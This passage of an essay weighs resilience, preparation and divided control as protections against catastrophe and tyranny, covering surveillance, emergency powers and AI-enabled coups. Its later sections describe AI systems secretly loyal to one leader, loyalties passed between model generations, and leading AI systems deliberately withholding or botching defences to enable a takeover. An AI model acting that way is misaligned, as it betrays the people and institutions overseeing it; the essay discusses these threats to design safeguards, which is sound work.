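The people who buy these filters and backups are often the ones they are supposed to protect against. Bernardi and colleagues end with nine recommendations. Eight give a role to governments or policymakers, and the ninth, releasing new systems in stages, is for AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise want the government to pass laws, provide money, build early warning systems and coordinate its agencies, though they doubt that the US federal government is good at this. A ruler who wanted the population to be defenceless could choose not to take these measures.

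The best reply is that a harmful ruler usually comes after other rulers, and may take over a country where a well-meaning predecessor has already paid for filters. If the predecessor gave them away, taking them back is slow, visible and unpopular. It is much easier to cut funding for defences that need a yearly budget, such as a national monitoring network. So a government worried about its successors should spend more on durable equipment in private hands than a simple comparison of costs would suggest.

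Toner also mentions state and local governments, companies and individuals as buyers, and Bernardi and colleagues mention philanthropists. Buterin worries that defences without a central owner are hard to sell at a profit, and he has spent years working on ways to fund them without a central planner. In his latest scheme, human jurors compare small samples of projects, and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgements to the rest. He acknowledges that an earlier method turned into a popularity contest in which obscure but essential projects got nothing. Such schemes are unlikely to pay for ventilating a country's schools any time soon.

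### Defence has to work in every domain

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, doubt that defence can keep up at all. They point out that defensive technology would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and they expect some weapons, especially biological ones, to be much easier to build than to stop. Nielsen (2025) argues more generally in *ASI existential risk* that a simple weapon can be very hard to defend against, and that nothing in nature guarantees a matching defence.

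Their objection is stronger than it may appear. An attack must get through every layer of defense to succeed, but attackers need to succeed in only one domain. If there are ten domains and a society has a 95% chance of withstanding an attack in each, its chance of withstanding all ten is only about 60%, assuming the chances are independent.

Defenders of resilience can answer that this sets the standard too high. A filter that halves the deaths in a pandemic saves many people even if it does nothing about nuclear weapons, and Barnett and Scher grant that defensive technology may avoid some risks. This answer works for catastrophes that vary in severity, but it is less reassuring if a single failure could kill everyone, which is the outcome Barnett and Scher worry about most.

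They also consider ways to improve the strategy, including strict controls on the supply chains of dangerous technologies and surveillance designed to limit abuse. Perhaps AI monitors could watch for weapons work and then have their memories wiped. But Barnett and Scher say the supply-chain controls would need much more government involvement, and someone would have to run the monitors. This is an awkward trade-off for the resilience view, because the additions that make defence more complete tend to put the controller back in charge of it.

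### A controller who moves first

A controller with the most capable AI might find new attacks faster than anyone else can build defences. Nielsen thinks society's habit of dealing with problems as they arise will work well in the short term, but he warns that it depends on change being slow enough. Toner has a similar worry about her own proposal. If AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive at once, she is pessimistic about society's chances.

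Some defences take many years to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the newest class of American nuclear missile submarine, the first of which formally began construction in 2020 and should be finished in 2031. If AI appreciably speeds up science, an adversary could find ways round such a system long before anyone could modify it. AI may also speed up AI research itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that this would bring offensive abilities before the defences against them, while institutions keep responding at their old pace. But rapid progress could also push governments to act sooner.

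Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, replies to a scenario in which AI systems wipe out humanity within a few years. He objects that it gives the attacker astonishing powers but leaves everyone else with roughly today's defences. The scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that a world with such medicine would also have far better protection against disease, and that a fair analysis would let both sides use the new technology.

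In the online discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, one commenter objected that the best defences in the scenario would all come from the leading AI systems, which are allied with one another. If a defence threatened to block their takeover, these systems could choose not to invent it or deliberately make a poor version. A human controller could do the same. A company chief who plans an attack, and whose company also sells the world its best security software, could leave one flaw unpatched. Buterin's reply therefore works only if defenders have their own capable AI. The commenter doubted that even hundreds of companies would be enough, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

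### Surveillance and political capture

Most of the defences discussed so far protect people from injury, but a power-seeker may not want to injure many people. A ruler can read everyone's messages, cancel elections and arrest opponents while leaving the air clean and the hospitals running.

Resilience can help somewhat here if it covers more than survival. Encryption is a dispersed protection for messages, as filters are for lungs. Narayanan and Kapoor count the free press among the things that a resilient society protects, and Buterin includes tools that help people judge what is true, such as Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add corrections to misleading posts. But a ruler can attack the institutions that many of these tools depend on, and the network's owner can switch Community Notes off. For a manipulated election, Bernardi and colleagues propose an impartial investigation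 and, in extreme cases, a rerun, as has happened in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia. If the government manipulated the election, someone else needs the power to order a new vote, which household equipment can't provide.

### When the view holds

Dispersed ownership is not enough if everyone depends on the same supplier. If a million households own the same brand of internet-connected air purifier, the manufacturer could stop every purifier with a software update. Narayanan and Kapoor recall the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when a flaw in one product exposed a large part of the world's computers. Devices are much harder to disable together when their owners use different suppliers.

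The defence must also keep working for long enough to matter after the controller withdraws permission. Suppose the controller cancels every licence, stops every update and closes every government office on the first day of the crisis. Masks would still work until they ran out, and a tested local backup would work if there were still power and someone who knew how to restore it. The American vaccine stockpile would be unavailable from the start.

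The last requirement is that the attacker's technology not be too far ahead of the defender's. The size of that gap depends on how many months behind the defenders are and how fast the technology is improving. Suppose a controller is six months ahead. If AI capability, by some measure, doubles every year, the controller's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the defenders'. If it doubles every month, the controller's system is 64 times as capable. Kapoor and Narayanan say openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. That may be close enough for defenders while progress is steady, but if progress speeds up sharply, a lag of a few months could let a controller find an attack that no filter, backup or proof was built to withstand.

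## The view that preparation gives a harmful ruler more power

Nobody can do much harm with an air filter. A ruler can do a great deal with a camera network, a secret laboratory or a law that allows government by decree, and well-meaning governments create all of these to prevent disasters or cope with them. The case against such preparations can be put in four steps:

1. Preventing some catastrophes requires surveillance, secrecy or emergency powers.
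2. These tools work for whoever controls them, whatever that person wants.
3. The controller may have harmful aims, either now or after a change of government.
4. So some preparation raises the risk of catastrophe.

The last step doesn't quite follow, because preparation raises the total risk only if it adds more danger from the ruler than it removes from everyone else. Suppose outsiders have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and a surveillance system would cut that to 1%. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a ruler with harmful aims, and that the system would raise this ruler's chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe from 10% to 60%. The system removes 9 percentage points of risk and adds 10 (20% of the 50-point increase), so the country ends up slightly worse off. But if outsiders had a 30% chance and the system cut it to 3%, it would remove 27 points and still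 add only 10, so it would be well worth having.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. People who disagree about such a system may accept the same logic but differ over how dangerous outsiders are or how much a bad ruler would gain.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for the first premise is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy.

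He asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Suppose anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Governments could ban nuclear physics, but the secret would leak or somebody would rediscover it. They could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

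The vulnerable world hypothesis is the general version of this story. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

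- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the most widely condemned crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its worst coordination problems, such as arms races.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. He calls them the apocalyptic residual.

He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

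Changing people's motives would probably not be enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or more than 100 people in a country of 100 million. Threats of punishment don't deter them, and a programme that reformed half of them would leave more than 50, each able to destroy a city. He concludes that a general defence needs police who can intercept almost anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate.

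Better policing helps against individuals with weapons that are easy to make, but it does little about a technology that rewards whichever state attacks first, because the danger then comes from governments themselves. Bostrom adds that stronger social control within states may have made wars between them worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

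### A surveillance system on standby

He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing might look like. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. The software blurs intimate images, and AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. He estimates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global GDP if the yearly cost fell to about $140 a person.

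Such a system might stop nearly every outsider, but it would also record nearly everything the government's opponents said and did. The overseers might catch an officer who spied on a neighbour, but the story leaves open who would stop the person the overseers report to.

Bostrom acknowledges that better social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. He also writes that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, the regime might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. But he says almost nothing about how likely these outcomes are, and he offers no overall verdict. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and instead describes what a general capacity to stabilise civilisation would require. Some readers still think he recommends it. *Enlightenment Values in a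 Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised his plan as a supposed cure-all, and a commenter objected that he claims only to have found one considerable reason in its favour.

Bostrom argues that a government that waits for a black ball to appear may act too late, because the warning might come only days or hours ahead and a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key.

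His first answer to that risk is a design he calls structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information they legitimately needed. He leaves open how likely this is to work in practice. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a worse one begun in a panic. Finally, he argues that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting in return for protection against devastation. That depends on how likely a black ball is, and someone who thinks easily made weapons of mass destruction are unlikely has little reason to accept that trade.

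Structured transparency is in some tension with Bostrom's account of global governance. He writes that, for his hypothesis, it would theoretically be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a scheme on everyone else. There would then probably be no independent parties able to refuse permission.

He suggests starting with smaller measures, such as background checks on staff in some laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials. A few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA for customers, instead of selling machines that let anyone make it. These measures would give a ruler far less power than requiring everyone to wear a camera around their neck. But he warns that they cover only some possible black balls and may not work for long.

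### Tyranny as the catastrophe

The economist Bryan Caplan considers a lasting tyranny one of the great catastrophes. In a passage from his chapter on totalitarianism that he quoted on Econlib (2008), he gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admits that this takes a lot of guesswork. He argues that turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes could easily lead to something worse.

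Caplan's main reason is the problem of succession, which he set out earlier on Econlib (2005). A totalitarian regime can outlive its founders only if it keeps finding successors who believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what they learn may weaken their belief in the regime. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind. Caplan therefore thinks the main political danger is movement towards world government, and the main technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession. Close surveillance of rising officials might well help solve it by exposing doubters early. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government would have no other country to move to.

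Caplan's 5% estimate is about half a percentage point per century if spread evenly over ten centuries. A global surveillance project that doubled this risk would add another half point. Someone who thought the project would reduce the risk from black balls by several points could accept that increase, unless they considered a thousand years of tyranny many times worse than the devastation the project prevented. However, the estimate leaves out national dictatorships and shorter-lived tyrannies, which are much more common and can also kill millions.

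Luke Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer, who study existential risk, worry about governments that exploit the fear of catastrophe to gain power. They also object that the elites who benefit from this way of thinking about risk often contribute to the risks. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, describe how Rafael Trujillo used a hurricane in the Dominican Republic in the early 1930s to declare martial law, impose "emergency taxes" on everyone and turn his government into one of the region's longest-lasting dictatorships. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 even though there had been no disaster.

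### Facial recognition and protest in China

Protest is one way people without office can restrain a ruler, so a tool that suppresses protest can weaken that restraint. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition suppresses protest in China. They gathered 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 and compared them with government contracts awarded to facial-recognition companies. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

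They first found that unrest leads the authorities to buy more of the technology. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, the police and other security agencies there increased their purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Unrest traced to local weather had a similar effect, which makes it less likely that a separate trend, such as economic growth, caused both the unrest and the purchases.

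It is harder to tell whether the technology works. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how places responded to weather that tends to bring people onto the streets. In prefectures whose security agencies had built up one standard deviation more facial-recognition contracts, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. It had at least 50% less effect where the agencies had also built up more high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The last result counts against the idea that cities that readily adopt new technology simply have fewer protests.

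The evidence is good but not conclusive. Two of the four versions of the main estimate are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a fairly weak standard. Police purchases, unlike the weather, aren't random, so another difference between the prefectures could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't believe China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

These results partly support the second premise, that the tools serve whoever controls them. Governments use the same technology to fight crime and manage traffic, and it can evidently also help reduce protests. But security agencies bought more of it just after unrest, so many agencies probably wanted it for political control from the beginning. The results therefore don't show a bad ruler inheriting a system that a good one had built for safety. A fall in protests is also much less severe than mass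 death, although it may make mass harm easier to carry out later.

Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. A ruler who needs fewer police officers has fewer people who might refuse an order. After companies won their first politically motivated contract, they produced about 49% more software over two years, including products for commercial customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Money spent on political control in one country can therefore make surveillance better and easier to buy elsewhere.

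### Weapons research in the name of defence

Scientists who work on defences against biological weapons often need the pathogens themselves. To test an anthrax vaccine, for example, a laboratory has to grow anthrax and expose vaccinated animals to it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows countries to keep dangerous agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, but it has no inspection system to check that their purposes are peaceful.

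Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for medicines and biotechnology. Its scientists secretly developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, in a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

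The secrecy also made an accident worse. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk that was part of the wider weapons programme, and more than 60 people died. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

Biopreparat supports the argument less than it may seem to, because it was offensive from the start, not a real defence programme that the Soviet leadership turned to making weapons. It does show that defensive research makes a good cover story, since vaccine and weapons factories can use much of the same equipment. If a country lets its government do secret defensive work, it has to trust officials who can say that any suspicious fermenter is there to make vaccine.

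The American anthrax letters would be a better example, if the official account of them is right, because the attacker's weapon and motive both came from his work in biodefence. In September and October 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Investigators suggested that he feared for the future of his vaccine programme and hoped an attack would revive it. He had also helped the FBI analyse spores from the letters.

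But no court tested the case, because Ivins killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors had charged him. The FBI used genetic tests to trace the spores to a flask in his care, but other people also had access to it. A committee of the US National Research Council found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. Some of his colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the powder without anyone noticing. The FBI had already pursued the wrong man, another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government paid millions of dollars to settle his lawsuit. The Justice Department has stood by its conclusion, which also rests on circumstantial evidence such as the hours Ivins spent alone in the laboratory at night.

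The case matters even if he was innocent, because the attacker's anthrax very probably came from legitimate science. The letters contained the Ames strain, which laboratories used for research. Yet preparedness also limited the damage. Health officials offered antibiotics to about 10,000 people who might have breathed in spores, and some of the drugs came from the national stockpile.

After the attacks, the United States spent several times as much on biodefence, and many more people gained access to dangerous pathogens. If each person with access has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing it in any year, the yearly chance of at least one misuse is about 1% with 1,000 people and nearly 10% with 10,000. The extra research has to reduce the danger from everyone else by enough to make up for this added risk.

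### Emergency powers and deaths in disasters

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, which usually give the executive some legislative and judicial powers and allow it to restrict civil rights. *Contracting for Catastrophe*, an article by Stefan Voigt, puts the share at about 70% at the end of the Second World War and notes that constitutions list a growing number of conditions that justify declaring an emergency. Ninety-nine governments declared one because of Covid in the spring of 2020 alone.

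The usual justification for emergency powers is that a government that can act quickly will save more lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested this in *Emergencies* by looking at natural disasters, which no government can stage as an excuse to declare an emergency. They had up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, each covering a year in which a disaster affected at least one in a thousand of a country's citizens.

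They scored constitutions with an index they introduced in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2016). Half of it measures how easy it is to declare an emergency, based on who can declare one, who has to agree and which grounds are allowed. The other half measures the powers the executive gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media. They then compared the scores with the number of deaths, adjusting for how many people the disaster affected and for income, population, region and type of government.

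*Emergencies* found that more executive power went with more deaths in disasters. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this link, while the overall ease of declaring an emergency made no clear difference. For disasters that affect the same number of people, the paper's figures imply about two-thirds more deaths under a constitution that gives the fullest power to suspend rights than under one that gives none. The 95% range is wide, from roughly 15% to 150% more deaths. The link was slightly stronger when the paper excluded the OECD countries, which are mostly rich.

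Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also suggest that broad government powers may hinder private relief efforts. They find more conflict in countries where an emergency gives the executive more power.

One of Bjørnskov and Voigt's own results weakens this explanation. The link between emergency provisions and deaths was about the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If people were dying because rulers abused their emergency powers, there should be more deaths when rulers invoke them. Badly governed countries may instead be more likely both to let their rulers suspend rights and to have poor hospitals or building inspectors who take bribes. Bjørnskov and Voigt point out that emergency provisions are no more generous in countries where disasters affect more people, so frequent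 disasters probably didn't produce the generous provisions. But bad government could still be a cause of both the provisions and the deaths.

The abuse explanation might still be partly right. The effect of declaring an emergency is hard to estimate precisely, perhaps because some governments use emergencies well and others badly. Rulers can also take extra powers without a declaration. *This Time is Different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that many governments used executive decrees instead of a state of emergency during the first wave of Covid. A government that did this after an earthquake would be counted as not having declared an emergency. But if rulers can take extra powers by decree, it is less clear why the wording of the emergency clauses should matter.

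The evidence that emergency provisions damage human rights is weaker than the evidence on deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt state that the easier it is to call an emergency, the more basic rights suffer. Their estimates for two human rights indices point that way as disasters get larger, but neither is statistically significant. Earlier research they cite is contradictory. Davenport found in 1996 that governments were less repressive if their constitutions had emergency provisions. In 2004 Keith and Poe found that tighter limits on the executive's emergency powers went with more human rights abuses, the opposite of the limits' purpose. Over two decades of disasters, the disaster study found no sign that broad powers to suspend rights save lives. It is therefore better evidence against that benefit than for the claim that emergency powers kill people, which it does not prove.

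### When governments break the emergency rules

Legal limits on emergency powers protect people only if governments obey them. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and judged 115 unlawful, or about 13%. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, broke the constitution while it lasted or kept it going for too long. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and emergencies after political turmoil were more likely to be unlawful than those after natural disasters.

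Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This is awkward for people who favour more checks, but it may be partly because stricter rules are easier to break. A president who declares an emergency with the consent of only one chamber acts unlawfully if the rules require both to agree, but lawfully if they require no consent at all.

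The pattern for democracies reversed during the Covid pandemic. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) reports that unlawful emergencies were then substantially more likely in democracies than elsewhere. A stronger rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions were each associated with a higher risk. Again, ministers in a country with demanding laws have more rules to break. Many of those ministers were probably in a hurry to stop the disease, so an unlawful emergency isn't good evidence of harmful aims. But a later leader who does have harmful aims can point out that respectable predecessors ignored the same rules.

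According to *This Time is Different?*, many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict media freedom. Other research cited in *Emergencies* finds that democratic decline often begins with a state of emergency, though many emergencies end without such a decline.

### Limits on misuse and the cost of going without

Supporters of preparation can reply that the tools don't have to be so easy to misuse. A law can make emergency powers expire, restrict data to a narrow purpose or let an outside auditor inspect how officials use a system. REGROUP (2025), a European policy paper on emergency law, argues that legal preparedness can protect both public health and fundamental rights. *Contracting for Catastrophe* also gives a reason to write emergency powers into the constitution. Governments without such provisions tend to rely on ordinary laws, which often become permanent, while constitutional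 provisions give some assurance that the measures will end.

An expiry date on emergency powers is useful only if someone other than the ruler decides whether to renew them. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it ever since. Requiring the legislature to vote on renewal is a stronger safeguard, at least when the ruler's party does not control the legislature.

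A system meant for one purpose is safest when its design prevents other uses. Police could learn who attended a meeting from a database of who stood near whom, but not from a laboratory's count of viruses in sewage. Singapore's government assured people that it would use data from its Covid contact-tracing programme only to trace contacts. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then limited this to serious crimes. Singapore's government was elected and the crimes were real, but the case shows how quickly existing data can be put to a second use.

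Outside auditors need access that the controller can't withdraw and a way to publish what they find. Even then, they usually discover abuse after it has happened. Bostrom's structured transparency would prevent some abuse, because the system wouldn't run without the other parties' permission. The evidence on emergencies suggests a simpler reform. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend limiting the extra powers that governments gain in an emergency, including those over private property, and keeping the power to suspend rights to a minimum. They admit that few politicians have any incentive to agree.

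These limits probably work better against careless officials than against determined tyrants. Governments stayed within the law in about 87% of the 853 emergencies, but the leaders most likely to cause mass harm may be over-represented in the other 13%.

The other reply is that people also die when a country doesn't prepare. A country that refuses to monitor disease finds outbreaks later, and one that bans research on dangerous pathogens may have no vaccine when it needs one. Refusing to build a tool also doesn't always keep it from a bad ruler. Chinese security agencies could buy facial recognition within a few months of a protest, so a government that declined to buy it would delay a repressive successor only briefly.

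The delay is longer for tools that take years to build. Bostrom argues for building surveillance early because a government can't improvise it in a crisis, but a new tyrant would face the same delay. Suppose a complete system takes six years to build and the next election is in four. A harmful leader who has to start from nothing may lose office before the system works, whereas one who inherits it can use it on the first day. AI could shorten this delay by speeding up construction, and it might also help a small group seize power. However, a country that doesn't build the system goes without its protection against outsiders while well-meaning leaders are in charge, which may be most of the time.

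## The view that control must be divided

A country can also build defences without letting any one person control them. James Madison gave the classic argument for this in *Federalist 51*, a February 1788 essay supporting the proposed American constitution. He thought the best protection against a gradual concentration of power was to give the people who run each branch of government the constitutional means and personal motives to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He reasoned that people need government because they are not angels, and that government needs controls because the people who run it are not angels either.

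Madison's argument doesn't depend on anyone being virtuous, including the people who resist. A senator may block a president's power grab out of love for the constitution or just to stay important, and the grab fails either way. But the senator needs both the means and the motive. A judge who can strike down an order has no motive to do so if she owes her career to the person who gave it, and an engineer who is horrified by his employer's plans can't resist them if he has nobody to tell.

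Madison also wrote that the defence should match the danger of attack. Checks that were strong enough for a president with human soldiers may be too weak for one whose soldiers are machines.

### Four ways to restrain a controller

Suppose a defence minister plans to use a fleet of armed drones to shut down parliament. The plan could fail in four ways:

- **Others can see it.** An inspector or a journalist finds out in time to warn parliament.
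- **Others can veto it.** The drones won't take off until a judge or a second minister approves the order.
- **Others have comparable capability.** A force outside the minister's command has drones that are just as good.
- **Subordinates can refuse.** The pilots and technicians stay at home.

Each of these protections works better alongside the others. A judge can't veto a plan that nobody has noticed, and a veto has no effect if the pilots obey the minister anyway. Comparable capability may decide the outcome when everything else fails, but a country that has to rely on it is close to civil war. Refusal is unusual because nobody has to design it. Any ruler who depends on thousands of soldiers and clerks runs the risk that some will say no. AI threatens this protection more directly than the others.

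### What AI could take away

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought examine how a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize a country. They consider AI systems far more capable than those available at the time, which would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They think company chiefs, heads of state and military officials are most likely to attempt such a coup, and they describe three risk factors.

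**A workforce loyal to one leader.** Even dictators currently need other people to fight, govern and work for them. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but the military rarely attempts one in a mature democracy, because soldiers stay loyal to its institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A leader who replaced soldiers and officials with obedient AI systems would no longer have to persuade anyone. The leader might not be planning a coup at first. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief can reasonably ask that military AI follow their orders. If war is close, the army may rush to adopt the AI before anyone decides how it should respond to illegal orders.

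**Secret loyalties.** A secretly loyal AI system is in effect a spy for whoever arranged its loyalty. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely to do this, especially once AI systems do most of the work of building new ones and few human engineers are left to notice. Each generation of AI could then pass the loyalty on to the next. Even if an army tests an AI system carefully before buying it, the test may come too late, because the loyalty may have been introduced generations earlier.

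**Exclusive access to decisive capabilities.** If everyone had equally good AI, a small group would still struggle to take over a country. But Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to shrink as costs rise, AI speeds up AI research and governments centralise the work. Access may also narrow within each project. A company might restrict a dangerous hacking system to a few staff but exempt its chief executive from the restriction. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed and may not carry over to AI. A six-month parliamentary inquiry is little use against a company whose AI does years of research in that time.

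The table sets these risk factors against the four ways of restraining a controller.

| | Others can see | Others can veto | Others have comparable capability | Subordinates can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loyal workforce** | Weaker, because fewer people witness what the leader does | Weaker, because machines may obey the leader over a court | Little direct effect | Removed |
| **Secret loyalties** | Removed | Weaker, because officials approve systems they misunderstand | Weaker, because rivals may rely on AI that serves someone else | Weaker, because the machines may ignore their official commanders |
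| **Exclusive access** | Weaker, because leaders can hide what their AI can do | Weaker, because AI can help a leader find legal loopholes | Removed | Weaker, because a leader could build new forces without human help |

None of the three abolishes a legal veto. A court would keep all its formal powers but might lose the people who used to enforce its rulings.

The risk factors also make each other worse. In a Forethought story set in 2030, Nathan Reeves runs a single US government AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, takes advice from an AI that nobody else can consult, and makes every new system secretly loyal to him. Outside testers find nothing, because his project is so far ahead of them. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves uses the army's robots to take over. He never sets out to hurt anyone and probably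 thinks he is preventing a war.

Davidson has some doubts that such a plan would work. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he pointed out that a real army would combine hundreds of different AI systems in complicated ways. Contractors would review the designs, and the military already looks for foreign spies, so it might be very hard for one person to secretly control the whole arrangement. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up".

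### Rules, security and shared access

Forethought's first remedy is to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, as AI companies already train them to refuse some other requests. The systems should follow the law and should not help anyone evade a company's security or plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. Government systems should not serve a political party. Companies would write these rules into their contracts with governments and into their model specs, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave.

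However, somebody has to interpret the rules when two authorities disagree about what is legal. If AI systems follow the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, those people gain enormous power. If the systems defer to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If they interpret the text for themselves, someone may find a loophole in it. Forethought is most confident in its advice to test both the systems and the rules extensively on strange cases beforehand.

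AI systems might also follow the law too strictly. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that the United States exists because some colonies broke away from Britain illegally. Davidson agreed that even a nuanced version of the rule might lock in too much. He suggested that AI systems could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. But he thought a country that automates its army can't avoid the question of whom the army supports in a constitutional crisis, because the software will contain some answer. Human soldiers don't reveal whom they will support until the crisis comes, which makes a coup harder to plot. A leader with private access to the army's AI might be able to find out in advance whom it would support.

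The second remedy is security that restricts senior executives as well as thieves. Several people would have to approve any use of a version of the AI that lacks safeguards. Different teams would handle different stages of development, and more than one person would review all the code. After training, the company would compute a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and store it in several safe places. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that companies could also deposit a copy of each model with a trusted outside body. Someone who planted a secret loyalty in a model could not delete that copy, so investigators with better methods might find the loyalty years later.

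Shared access is meant to prevent one group from having much better AI than everyone else. Forethought recommends different degrees of sharing for different capabilities:

- The public should usually have AI that is good at strategy and general office work.
- Employees and outside auditors should have AI that is good at AI research, so that nobody can plant a loyalty too sophisticated for others to detect.
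- The people who secure critical systems should get hacking capabilities before anyone else does.
- Military capabilities should stay restricted, but several government bodies should oversee them.

When a company withholds a strategic capability from the public, Forethought wants trusted outsiders to have the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. Hadshar would include the legislature, the courts and investigative journalists. Forethought does not want everything made public, because wider access also gives more people a chance to misuse the technology.

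### Several suppliers and smaller commands

Forethought wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers, so that no one company can control all the weapons through AI that is secretly loyal to it. The suppliers must also use AI from different projects. Otherwise one project could corrupt everything they build, and the suppliers would share a common cause of failure, as two warehouses do when one official controls both.

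A second supplier helps less if it can't stop the first. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of having planted a secret loyalty. With one supplier, the chance that the whole army secretly serves someone else is 5%. With two independent suppliers, the chance that both have planted a loyalty is only 0.25%, but the chance that at least one has is nearly 10%. If half an army is enough for a coup and the honest half can't intervene, adding the second supplier almost doubles the risk of a coup.

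Davidson told AXRP that a coup might succeed with a tenth of the armed forces if the other nine-tenths did nothing, because a coup depends on convincing everyone that it has already won. He proposes having two companies' AI systems restrain each other. One company's AI could control a robot while the other's could shut the robot down, and each could audit the other for secret loyalties. A coup would then need both companies' systems to be disloyal, but one disloyal system might be enough to disable the robots during a war.

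Forethought also wants to limit how many autonomous weapons any one person can command. An army could keep its ordinary hierarchy and put each junior officer in charge of a few machines, so that a general who wanted a thousand of them would need the help of many officers, who could refuse. Alternatively, large groups of weapons could act together only after several people had approved the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. More tentatively, Forethought suggests forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

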